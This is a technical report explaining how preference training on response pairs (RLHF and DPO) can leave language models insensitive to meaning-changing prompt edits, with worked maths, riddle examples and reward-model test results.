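# Why preference optimisation on response pairs can leave language models insensitive to changes in the prompt

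## How preference training works and what it means to be insensitive to the prompt

Most large language models go through preference training late in their development. A model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers then collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, have people or another AI model pick the better response in each pair, and adjust the model to produce more responses like the ones picked. The two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, credit RLHF with better instruction-following and fewer harmful outputs. A suspected side effect of preference training is that the model's answers depend too little on the details of the prompt.

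A riddle can illustrate insensitivity to the prompt. A cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. How can that be? The stock answer is that Friday is the name of his horse. If the last day is changed to Monday, simple counting gives the right answer, because three days after Friday is Monday. A model that still explains that Friday is the horse, with exactly the same confidence, has not responded to the change. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, built thirty such pairs and found that, for nine models run without extended reasoning, about half of the answers to the altered riddles still relied on a trick. The study did not measure confidence, so the equal confidence in the example is an assumption.

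### From response pairs to a trained model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, written π(y | x), where x is the prompt and y is the response. Researchers call the model being trained a policy, a term from reinforcement learning that means a rule for choosing actions.

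Before preference training, developers usually fine-tune the model on good example answers. They keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, called the reference model π_ref, to measure later changes against. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, describes the usual way of gathering data. The fine-tuned model produces two responses to a prompt, and a human labeller says which is better. Each judgement is recorded as a fixed-prompt pair: the prompt x, the preferred response y_w (w for "winning") and the rejected response y_l (l for "losing"). For the original riddle, x might be the Friday version, y_w the answer about the horse, and y_l the answer that three days after Friday is Monday. The record contains nothing about the Monday version, for which y_l would be the better response.

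To turn such choices into something a model can learn from, both methods normally use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a numerical reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers y_w to y_l under prompt x. Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a reward gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%.

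RLHF proper has two stages. In the reward-modelling stage, developers train a separate network, the reward model r_φ, to score responses so that the Bradley-Terry formula fits the recorded choices (φ stands for the network's adjustable parameters). They minimise

$$L_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where D is the dataset and 𝔼 an average over it. The loss is small when the reward model scores the winner well above the loser.

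In the reinforcement-learning stage, the policy π_θ, with parameters θ, writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity it maximises is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\big]$$

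D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and the positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only for text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

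DPO does not use a separate reward model. It starts from the known result that, under the optimal policy for the objective just given, each response's probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by e^(r(x, y)/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A smaller β gives the reward more influence. If one response has a reward 1 higher than another, its odds relative to the other rise about 2.7-fold at β = 1 and about 22,000-fold at β = 0.1.

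Rafailov and colleagues ran this relation backwards. If rewards determine the best policy, a policy also determines the rewards for which it would be best, and these equal β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. What remains is the gap between r̂_w, which stands for β log(π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)), and r̂_l, the same expression with y_l in place of y_w. The DPO loss puts this gap into the Bradley-Terry formula:

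$$L_{DPO}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \sigma(\hat{r}_w - \hat{r}_l)\big]$$

Each of the two terms, r̂_w and r̂_l, is the implicit reward of a response. It is positive if the policy is more likely than the reference model to produce that response, and negative if it is less likely. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the horse answer and halved that of the counting answer. The implicit rewards are then about +0.07 and −0.07, σ of the difference is about 0.53, and the loss on this pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.63. Each further step on the pair pushes the log-probability of y_w under x up and that of y_l under the same x down. Pairs that the implicit reward still ranks in the wrong order get more weight.

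RLHF and DPO are closely related, though how closely is disputed. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that they agree only under an unstated assumption, which fails when the reference model favours the rejected response too strongly. In that case, RLHF still balances reward against staying near the reference model, as intended, and may leave the rejected response more probable. DPO instead optimises the improvement over the reference model. This difference matters little for prompt sensitivity, because the reward-model loss and the DPO loss both only compare two responses to the same prompt x.

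### Two opposite faults

The Monday riddle is a counterfactual prompt because it differs from the original in one controlled respect. It results from a meaning-changing edit, which is an edit that makes a different response correct or preferable. A paraphrase, a typo or a doubled space is normally a meaning-preserving edit, so the response should stay the same. Prompt insensitivity is the failure to change the response after a meaning-changing edit.

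*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines this failure precisely for medical diagnosis. It pairs a typical patient description with a "trap" version that changes only the decisive evidence, so that a competing disease becomes the correct diagnosis. A model fails in this way if it diagnoses the typical case correctly and then gives the same diagnosis for the trap. The main measure, the Bias Trap Rate, is the share of correctly diagnosed typical cases for which this happens. Restricting the count to those cases is sensible, since a model that could not identify the original disease cannot show that it ignored the edit. The rate also does not count as failures the trap cases in which the model switches to a third, wrong diagnosis.

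The opposite fault is to change a correct answer when nothing relevant has changed. *perturber* (2026), which describes a software tool for making harmless edits, lists cases in which a typo or a doubled space turned a right answer into a wrong one. In earlier work on image classifiers, *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) argued that deep networks are both too sensitive to changes irrelevant to the task and too invariant to relevant ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) then studied a trade-off between the two faults, which suggests that reducing one may worsen the other.

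A single model can have both faults, and a test for only one of them can make the model look better than it is. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tests models on mathematics problems edited in two ways. In the first, the researchers changed one number so that the old answer became wrong, and counted how often the model still gave it. In the second, they paraphrased the problem and counted correct answers. The table shows these two scores for three imaginary models that all solve the unedited problems.

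| Imaginary model | Old answer returns after a number changes (ideal: 0%) | Correct answer after a paraphrase (ideal: 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats its first answer after every edit | 100% | 100% |
| Switches to some other answer after every edit | 0% | 0% |
| Changes its answer only when the solution changes, and then correctly | 0% | 100% |

If a test only paraphrases the prompt, a model that never changes its answer looks as good as a careful one. An erratic model looks just as good if the test only changes numbers in the prompt and checks whether the answer changes, even if every new answer is wrong. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) likewise warns that its own method would count a model producing generic, template-like content as perfectly stable.

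One protection is to give credit only when a model handles both halves of a pair correctly. *PairPref* (2026) tests whether models use a remembered personal preference at the right moment. It puts the same request in two situations, one where the model should use the preference and one where it should set it aside. To earn credit on the strictest score, the model must do both and complete the request each time. A model that never uses the preference gets no credit, even though it avoids using it too often.

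All of this depends on sorting the edits correctly, which can be difficult. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical triage advice, rewrote cases to change the patient's gender or the tone of the message. The researchers then excluded every case in which the clinicians' majority verdict changed after the rewrite, which removed roughly a tenth to a quarter of the cases, depending on the rewrite. The riddles raised a similar difficulty because some altered versions still had a logically valid trick answer. Fascendini and colleagues accepted such answers as correct in their main analysis.

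### What "equally confident" means

Overconfidence is the amount by which a model's confidence in its answers exceeds its accuracy. The model can state its confidence as a figure ("90% sure"), or researchers can measure it from the model's internal probabilities, such as the probability it assigns to the word "true" when asked whether a given answer is true. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tested four models on the Spanish medical residency examination and reports mean confidence between 0.91 and 0.99, with accuracy between 0.62 and 0.76. Confidence figures can also fail to form a coherent set of probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that the confidence models assigned to four mutually exclusive options added up to more than 100% on average, under every method of measurement it tried.

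Overconfidence and prompt insensitivity are separate properties, though insensitivity can produce overconfidence. Suppose a model always reports 90% confidence, and answers 85% of a set of riddles correctly but only 50% of the altered versions. It is overconfident by 5 percentage points on the originals and by 40 on the altered riddles, because its accuracy fell but its confidence did not. If its confidence had also fallen to 50%, it would have given as many wrong answers, but users would have had some warning.

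Real models differ on this point. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited an on-device model that stated a confidence close to 99% almost regardless of whether it was right. *Caliper* (2026) tested five fairly small open models on questions about cause and effect, and found that confidence dropped more on the items that an edit turned from right to wrong than on those that stayed right. Whether confidence stays the same after an edit therefore needs to be measured in each case.

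Preference training might also raise a model's confidence for reasons unrelated to edited prompts. The reward models tested in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) gave higher rewards to responses with high confidence scores, even when the researchers had assigned the scores at random. A policy trained against such a reward model could learn to express high confidence on every prompt while still interpreting each one correctly.

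### Three claims in one

The thesis that preference training on response pairs makes models insensitive to their prompts combines three claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others.

- The objective claim: the training objective contains no direct comparison between prompts.
- The training claim: training on such data weakens the dependence of the model's responses on the prompt.
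- The explanation claim: this weakening accounts for failures that researchers observe in finished models.

The claim about the objective rests on the mathematics and on what the datasets contain. Neither loss has a term that compares prompts directly, by holding one response fixed and recording which of two prompts it fits better. Such a comparison might show, for example, that the horse answer fits the Friday riddle better than the Monday one. A developer could still supply much of the same information by adding a second record with the Monday riddle as its prompt and the preference between the two answers reversed. Together, the two records form crossed pairs, in which each response wins under one prompt and loses under the other. The ordinary procedure allows crossed pairs but doesn't require them.

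The training claim does not follow from the objective claim. Every probability in the DPO loss is conditional on x, the reference model has usually learned to use prompts before preference training begins, and one network handles all the prompts in the dataset, so what it learns from one can carry over to another. Finding out whether the dependence weakens in practice requires measuring the same model before and after preference training or, better, comparing two training runs that differ only in whether the data contain such reversals. Tests of reward models provide evidence about an intermediate step, since a reward model that scores a response almost the same under any prompt gives the policy little training signal to use the prompt.

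The explanation claim is the hardest to establish, because finished models have had other training besides preference training. Famous riddles and their solutions are all over the internet, so a model may have memorised the horse answer long before any labeller compared two responses. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) attributes similar errors on altered logic puzzles to memorised solutions. A model's failure on an altered riddle could therefore come from either memorisation or preference training. The case for preference training would be stronger if the failure appeared or grew during that stage, and shrank when developers changed only the preference data.

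## What a comparison of two answers to one prompt can and cannot teach

Suppose one reward model scores the horse answer to the Friday riddle 3 and the counting answer 1, while another scores them 103 and 101. Both predict that a judge will pick the horse answer about 88% of the time, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between the scores, which is 2 in each case. Collecting more judgments on these two answers therefore cannot provide evidence for one model over the other.

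The same holds for any quantity c(x) that depends on the prompt alone. Adding it to the rewards of both responses leaves the gap between them unchanged:

$$\big[r(x, y_w) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x, y_l) + c(x)\big] = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)$$

The reward-model loss therefore does not change either. DPO relies on the same cancellation. The term that depends only on the prompt in its implicit reward is β log Z(x), where

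$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

Z(x), the partition function, is the number that rescales the best policy's probabilities so that they sum to one. It is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can calculate it exactly for a real language model. DPO is practical because Z(x) cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so it never has to be calculated.

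Rewards learned from such pairs are therefore not comparable between prompts. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts. For example, the horse answer might score 3 under the Friday riddle and 5 under the Monday riddle, but still be the worse answer to the Monday riddle because the counting answer scores 7 there.

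### Why the missing term may not matter

It would be a mistake to conclude that a model trained this way cannot learn to treat the two riddles differently. A policy never has to choose between prompts. It receives one prompt and has to produce a response to it, and for that only the reward gaps under that prompt matter. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* writes the best policy π* for the RLHF objective in a form that makes this plain:

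$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{ref}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_2 \mid x)} + \frac{r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)}{\beta}$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of y1 against y2. The right side contains the reference model's log-odds and the reward gap, and any c(x) cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that two reward functions have the same best policy if they differ only by a term that depends only on the prompt.

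The policy therefore doesn't need the information that fixed-prompt pairs leave out. If developers collect enough comparisons under each of the Friday and Monday riddles, training can recover the right gap for each, and the best policy gives the horse answer to one and the counting answer to the other. Nobody has to judge which riddle the horse answer fits better. This reply to the thesis is hard to fault mathematically, and any version of the thesis that ignores it is wrong.

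The reply holds only under certain conditions. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) states that the policy must be flexible enough to be treated as an arbitrary function and that the preference data must follow the Bradley-Terry model. The comparisons must also cover the responses that matter under each prompt. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, point out that the DPO loss stays the same if the log-probabilities of both responses in a pair rise or fall by the same amount. Suppose the reference model gives the horse answer a probability of 40%, the counting answer 20% and all other answers 40%. If training moves these to 20%, 5% and 75%, the horse answer goes from twice as likely as the counting answer to four times as likely, and the loss falls, but 75% of the probability now lies on answers that nobody compared.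 Guo and colleagues show that this freedom to move both log-probabilities together disappears when the part of the loss that needs no preference labels covers all possible responses.

Real datasets are far from covering every prompt. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on pairs of answers to 32,000 prompts, drawn at random from a widely used collection. Such a sample is unlikely to include many prompts alongside minimally edited versions that reverse the preference, unless someone adds those versions deliberately.

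Sparse coverage alone does not cause the fault. If a policy were stored as a table with a separate row of probabilities for each prompt, training on the Friday riddle would change the Friday row and leave the Monday row as it was in the reference model. Preference training can damage the model's handling of the Monday riddle only if an update made under one prompt changes behaviour under another. This can happen in neural networks because the same parameters serve every prompt. If the data also included comparisons for the Monday riddle, training on them would counteract any harmful change. The fault therefore requires both gaps in coverage and parameters shared between prompts, at least in a network flexible enough to fit all the comparisons.

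*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses how an update carries over. Take one small training step on the pair (x, y_w, y_l), whose loss is ℓ. The reward of some other prompt and response, x̄ and ȳ, then changes by approximately

$$\Delta r(\bar{x}, \bar{y}) \approx -\eta \, \big\langle \nabla r(\bar{x}, \bar{y}),\, \nabla \ell(x, y_w, y_l) \big\rangle$$

where η is the learning rate, ∇ denotes the slope with respect to each parameter, and the angle brackets multiply the two lists of slopes item by item and add up the results. The change is large when the parameters that would lower the loss on the trained pair also strongly affect the other reward. In a separate reward model, the carry-over depends on how the network represents the responses internally. The paper argues that implicit rewards such as DPO's depend more on the particular tokens in a response.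 A stock answer has exactly the same tokens before and after an edit to the prompt, which suggests that DPO is exposed to this kind of carry-over, though only an experiment could show how much of it occurs.

Preference training also depends on carry-over to be useful. A model that learns to write clearly from a few thousand prompts should write clearly on others too. Carry-over becomes a problem when the learned preference was right only for the original prompt.

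### The part of the reward that ignores the prompt

To separate the two kinds of preference, one can split the reward into three parts:

$$r(x, y) = c(x) + g(y) + h(x, y)$$

The term c(x) depends only on the prompt and cancels. The prompt-free reward g(y) depends only on the response. The remaining term, the interaction h(x, y), is how much better or worse a response is under this prompt than in general. Correct spelling probably belongs mostly in g. The horse answer is right when the cowboy leaves on Friday and wrong when he leaves on Monday, and that difference belongs in h.

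Comparing two answers to a single prompt cannot separate g, the prompt-free part of the reward, from h, the part that comes from the interaction between prompt and answer. The comparison between y1 and y2 under prompt A depends on the margin, which is the reward of y1 minus that of y2. This margin is the sum of a prompt-free part and an interaction part, so a margin of 0.5 could be all prompt-free, all interaction or any mixture.

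Suppose a judge preferred y1 to y2 under prompt A. Under prompt B, y2 is the better response, and the reference model already favours it over y1 by 100 to 1, but the dataset has no comparison for B. Let β be 0.1, as in D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' experiments. Before training, the policy matches the reference model, so the margin between the implicit rewards is zero and the loss on the pair is log 2, or about 0.693.

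Now suppose training produces a prompt-free margin of 0.5 in favour of y1. The loss on A falls to log(1 + e^(−0.5)), which is 0.474. The same margin applies under B. Dividing it by β gives 5, so the odds of y1 are multiplied by e^5, or about 148, and go from 100 to 1 against y1 to about 1.5 to 1 in its favour. Before training, the policy would almost always have answered B correctly. It now gets B wrong more often than not, even though the training loss has fallen.

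Adding the reversed pair for B, in which y2 beats y1, removes the incentive. A prompt-free margin m now lowers the loss on one pair and raises it on the other, and the mean is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\big(1 + e^{-m}\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\big(1 + e^{m}\big)$$

This is smallest at m = 0, where it equals 0.693, so a margin must depend on the prompt to improve on the untrained policy. It can do so by favouring y1 under A and y2 under B. The table compares three ways of reaching a margin of 0.5 under A.

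| Margin of y1 over y2 under A | Margin under B | Loss on the A pair alone | Mean loss with the reversed B pair | Odds of y1 against y2 under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 (entirely prompt-free) | 0.474 | 0.724 | about 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 (no carry-over) | 0.474 | 0.584 | 1 to 100 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 (reversed with the prompt) | 0.474 | 0.474 | about 1 to 15,000 |

The loss on the A pair alone is the same in all three cases. Which case a network ends up near depends on its architecture, its earlier training and the other pairs in the dataset.

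The size of this effect depends on the assumed numbers. Under B, y1 overtakes y2 only if the prompt-free margin exceeds β log 100, about 0.46. With β at 0.5 instead of 0.1, a margin of 0.5 would multiply the odds of y1 by only 2.7, and y2 would still lead by about 37 to 1. The margin learned under A is also unlikely to carry over to B in full. In a toy reward with one parameter for the prompt-free margin and another for a margin that applies only under A, each training step raises both equally, so half of the total margin carries over. When the margin under A reaches 0.5, y2 still leads under B by about 8 to 1. But the loss on a single pair keeps falling as its margin grows, so further training keeps raising it, and at a margin of 0.92 under A the two answers are equally likely under B.

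Reversed pairs also have to be common enough, or easy enough to learn from. Suppose nine comparisons favour y1 for every one that favours y2. If a model could use only a prompt-free margin, the best margin would be log 9, about 2.2, with a mean loss of 0.325. At β = 0.1, that margin multiplies the odds of y1 by about 3.5 billion. A model that could also use the interaction would reach a lower loss, and DPO helps it do so by giving each misranked pair, at that margin, nine times the weight of a correctly ranked one. The rare pairs therefore push the model towards using the prompt, but they don't guarantee that it learns the right distinction. Crossed pairs for A and B also don't determine what the model does under a third prompt, because that depends on its learning which kind of change in the prompt reverses the preference.

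In ordinary preference data, the two responses also usually differ in length, tone, layout and content, and the label does not show which difference led to the preference. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tried to reduce this ambiguity by having a stronger model make small improvements to an answer, then pairing the revision with the original. With their new training objective, these pairs raised the model's best score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions, by 7.65 points, compared with 4.65 for pairs that a judge had chosen from the model's own answers. With DPO, the gains were 0.55 points for the revised pairs and 4.00 for the judged pairs. These results do not measure sensitivity to the prompt, because MixEval-Hard does not test edited prompts. Revising the answer also leaves the prompt fixed, so the pairs can narrow down why one answer was preferred but cannot show for which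 prompts the other answer would be better.

### Comparing one answer under two prompts

An obvious remedy is to record the comparison that is missing: y1 fits prompt A better than prompt B. In DPO, however, such a prompt-side comparison brings back the term that used to cancel. Write ρ(x, y) for π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), the ratio inside the implicit reward. Then

$$r(A, y_1) - r(B, y_1) = \beta \log \rho(A, y_1) - \beta \log \rho(B, y_1) + \beta \log Z(A) - \beta \log Z(B)$$

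Z(A) and Z(B) are sums over all responses to two different prompts, so they generally differ. The problem first mattered in practice for models that answer questions about pictures, where the picture is part of the prompt. Several methods had trained such models to give the same description a higher implicit reward under the right picture than under a wrong one. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) and *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) both object that these methods left out the difference between the two partition terms, which amounts to assuming that it is zero.

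Liu and colleagues work out how omitting the partition terms affects training. Let u be the part of the expression above that depends on the policy, and c the difference between the partition terms. The correct update weights each example by σ(−(u + c)), while the shortened loss weights it by σ(−u). At the start of training, when u is zero, the shortened loss gives every example a weight of 0.5, whereas the correct weight would be 0.12 if c were 2 and 0.88 if c were −2. The shortened loss therefore gives some examples too much influence and others too little, but on this evidence the methods are still of some use, because each example pushes the policy in the correct direction.

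A single prompt-side comparison has a more basic problem that does not depend on DPO. Suppose y1 and y2 have rewards of 0.5 and 0 under A, and 0 and 0.5 under B, so y1 fits A better. Now add 2 to both rewards under B, as might happen if B were an easy question with mostly good answers. The reward of y1 is then 2 under B and 0.5 under A, so the prompt-side comparison is reversed. The best policy is unchanged because the gaps within each prompt are the same. A separate reward model has no partition function, but it could still satisfy the comparison by scoring every response higher under A, which would teach the policy nothing about when to give y1.

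The crossed comparison avoids this by using all four combinations of prompt and response:

$$\big[r(A, y_1) - r(A, y_2)\big] - \big[r(B, y_1) - r(B, y_2)\big]$$

Each prompt appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so β log Z(A) and β log Z(B) cancel, along with any other term that depends only on the prompt. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) use this quantity in *IOPO*, a method for teaching models to follow detailed instructions. The same four terms can be regrouped as two prompt-side comparisons, one of how much better y1 fits A than B and one of how much better y2 fits B than A. The partition terms left over from the first comparison are equal and opposite to those from the second, so prompt-side comparisons are valid in DPO as long as they come in matched pairs.

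The four-term quantity has its own weakness, because the prompt-free reward cancels too. If the margin of y1 over y2 is 3 under A and 2 under B, the difference is 1 and the loss is 0.313. Margins of 0.5 and −0.5 give the same difference and the same loss. But in the first case, training has made y1 more likely relative to y2 under B, where y2 is the better response. Treating the crossed pairs as two ordinary DPO examples, as Liu and colleagues do, avoids this because each prompt's margin must have the right sign by itself. The mean loss is then 1.09 for margins of 3 and 2, and 0.47 for margins of 0.5 and −0.5.

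There are two other ways around the partition problem. The first, used by Deng and colleagues, is to put both pictures into a single prompt with an instruction to answer about the first or the second. The preferred and rejected responses then share one prompt, so the partition term cancels as usual. Because the model trains on two pictures at a time but is normally given one, they add another term to the loss to reduce the difference between the two situations. The second way is to learn the partition term. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) explains that this is necessary when the data consist of single scored responses, since there is no second response to the same prompt that would let the term cancel.

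### The mutual-information reading

*The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2025) derives RLHF and DPO from a lower bound on mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The two variables are the policy and a hypothetical model that produces the preferred responses, not the prompt and the response. Showing that preference training maximises mutual information between prompts and responses would undermine this report's thesis, because responses that ignore the prompt carry no information about it. The derivation also assumes that preferred and rejected responses come from two reweighted versions of the original model, that each preferred response is compared with a single rejected one, and that the function used to estimate the information takes a particular form. Even under these assumptions, the result concerns only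 how closely the policy matches the preferred responses. A policy could match them on the labelled prompts and still give the same answers to prompts they do not fit.

The information that a prompt and response share does affect training if the rejected responses come from other prompts. Li and colleagues trained a small scoring layer to rate genuine picture captions above rejected ones. They show that when the rejected captions are drawn at random from other pictures, the ideal score measures how much more likely a caption is given this picture than in general. Such a score must depend on the picture, but it may reflect only the topic. It could then miss an edit to one detail of the prompt, and rate an accurate and an inaccurate caption about horses equally highly. In their experiment, a layer trained with only these random rejected captions reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse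 on a standard benchmark than the same model without this training. They attribute this to shortcuts based on length and style. The layer learned much more from rejected captions made by changing one fact, such as the colour of a fence.

### How RLHF differs from DPO

RLHF trains its reward model on the same fixed-prompt pairs, which leave the same ambiguity between prompt-free reward and interaction. The important difference is that RLHF's reinforcement-learning stage can include prompts for which nobody has compared responses. If B is among them and the policy has started to give y1 there, the reward model will score y1 as a response to B. DPO has no equivalent step, so when the labelled pairs do not include B, nothing in the training corrects what carries over from A.

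Whether the correction goes the right way depends on the reward model. If it has learned from other comparisons to score y2 0.5 higher than y1 under B, reinforcement learning pushes the policy further towards y2. This remains true when developers adjust the scores separately for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier RLHF work shifted rewards to average zero under every prompt. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning method, does something similar by sampling several responses to a prompt and subtracting the group's average reward from each response's reward. Suppose the reward model gives y1 and y2 scores of 7.5 and 7 under A, and 3 and 3.5 under B. If a group contains one of each, the centred scores are +0.25 and −0.25 under A, and −0.25 and +0.25 under B. Centring removes c(x), which made the scores generally higher under A but does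 not affect the best policy. It keeps both g and h, so the ranking of y1 and y2 still reverses between the prompts.

Sampling also affects how quickly any of this happens. If the policy favours y2 under B by 100 to 1 and these are the only two responses, a group of eight will include y1 only about 8% of the time. In all the other groups the responses are identical, so their centred scores are zero and the reward has no effect. A mistaken reward for y1 would therefore act slowly at first. DPO, by contrast, can raise the probability of y1 under B through shared parameters even if the policy never produces it there.

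But scoring the policy under its actual prompt does not help if the reward model has learned only a margin between responses that ignores the prompt. If the reward model scores y1 higher by 0.5 under both A and B, the best policy is the same as in the DPO example, with odds of about 1.5 to 1 in favour of the wrong response to B. More training on B would only bring the policy closer to those odds.

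## Tests of whether reward models read the prompt

The last example assumed a reward model that prefers y1 to y2 by the same amount under both prompts. Researchers can test real reward models for this fault without training a policy, because they can score any response under any prompt, including a prompt the response wasn't written for.

The simplest test, a mismatch test, scores a response under another response's prompt and measures how far the score falls. Since the response stays the same, the prompt-free reward g cancels, so a large fall does not show that g is small. A question-removal test deletes the prompt, or replaces it with an empty instruction, and checks whether the model still ranks the responses in the same order. If it does, it either ignores the prompt or can infer it from the responses. A ranking-reversal test uses one set of responses with several prompts, each suited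 to a different response, so that the correct winner changes with the prompt. This test comes closest to the crossed pairs of the previous section, because a model that ignores the prompt cannot rank the same two responses correctly under both prompts.

### Answers scored under the wrong prompt

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) is mainly about selecting good training data from responses to many prompts, but it also uses the mismatch test to measure how much reward models' scores depend on the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the validation set of HelpSteer2, a public dataset with two human-rated responses to each prompt. They scored every response under its own prompt and four others drawn at random.

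The mismatch margin is the average drop in a response's score when it is paired with a wrong prompt instead of its own, measured in standard deviations of the original scores. It was between 3.16 and 3.65 for five of the six reward models, with 95% intervals extending less than 0.1 either side. For the sixth, the Tulu 3 reward model, it was 1.09 (95% interval 1.04 to 1.14). Depending on the model, responses scored higher under their own prompt than under all four wrong ones in 88% to 99% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance.

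These falls might have occurred because some prompts get high scores whatever the response. To check, the researchers paired every prompt with the same stock reply. The original prompt then scored higher than all four random ones about 20% of the time, as expected by chance, so the large falls do reflect how well the prompt and response match.

They also tried wrong prompts closer to the original, which asked for a related task, only part of the original task, or more than the original task. The last column of the table gives the average absolute change in score when a language model merely reworded the prompt.

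| Reward model | Random prompt | Related task | Narrower question | Broader question | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.16 | 2.16 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.60 | 2.55 | 1.26 | 1.19 | 0.23 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 1.09 | 1.08 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 3.65 | 1.90 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 3.25 | 2.16 | 1.29 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
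| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 1.77 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.12 |

Replacing the prompt with a broader question lowered the score four to six times as much as a paraphrase changed it, which counts against the claim that these models barely read the prompt. But for every model except Tulu 3, the broader question lowered the score only a fifth to a third as much as a random prompt did. With the narrower question, 21% to 31% of responses did not score higher under their original prompt. Some of these may not be errors, because a full answer to a question often answers part of it well too, and nobody rated the responses under the new prompts.

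None of these tests covers the riddle case. A reward model that recognises only the topic of a response would give both the horse answer and the counting answer low scores under a request for a cake recipe, and so achieve a large mismatch margin. It could still prefer the horse answer under both the Friday and Monday riddles. The drop in score for being off topic is the same for both answers, so it cancels out in the difference between their scores.

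The margins also depend on formatting. Five of the six models normally receive a special marker at the end of the response. When the researchers left it out, the newer Skywork model's margin fell from 3.16 to 0.51, and URM's fell from 3.25 to 0.28. A low margin may therefore mean only that the tester formatted the input differently from the training data.

### How scores vary between prompts

Another of their statistics, the between-prompt share, is easy to misread. It is the fraction of the variation in scores that lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. If a reward model scores two responses to one prompt 2.9 and 3.1, and two responses to another 6.9 and 7.1, the share is close to 1. On HelpSteer2, the share ranged from 0.34 (0.24 to 0.43) for URM to 0.64 (0.57 to 0.71) for Tulu 3. For the human ratings, it was effectively zero, at −0.01 (−0.11 to 0.10).

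These shares are weak evidence of whether a model uses the prompt. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the shares were still 0.44 to 0.59. Responses to the same prompt resemble one another, so their scores can cluster even if the model is never given the prompt. Pairwise training also does not determine c(x), and a different c(x) can raise or lower the share.

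The sibling-rating regression predicts a response's score from its own human rating and that of another response to the same prompt (its sibling). The most useful data for this come from the older HelpSteer dataset, where the researchers used 378 prompts with four rated responses each. A rise of one standard deviation in a response's own rating went with a rise of 0.39 to 0.59 standard deviations in its score. The same rise in the sibling's rating added 0.11 to 0.16, and every interval lay above zero. On HelpSteer2, where the average human rating hardly varied between prompts, the sibling effect ranged from 0.01 (−0.04 to 0.07) to 0.11 (0.04 to 0.17).

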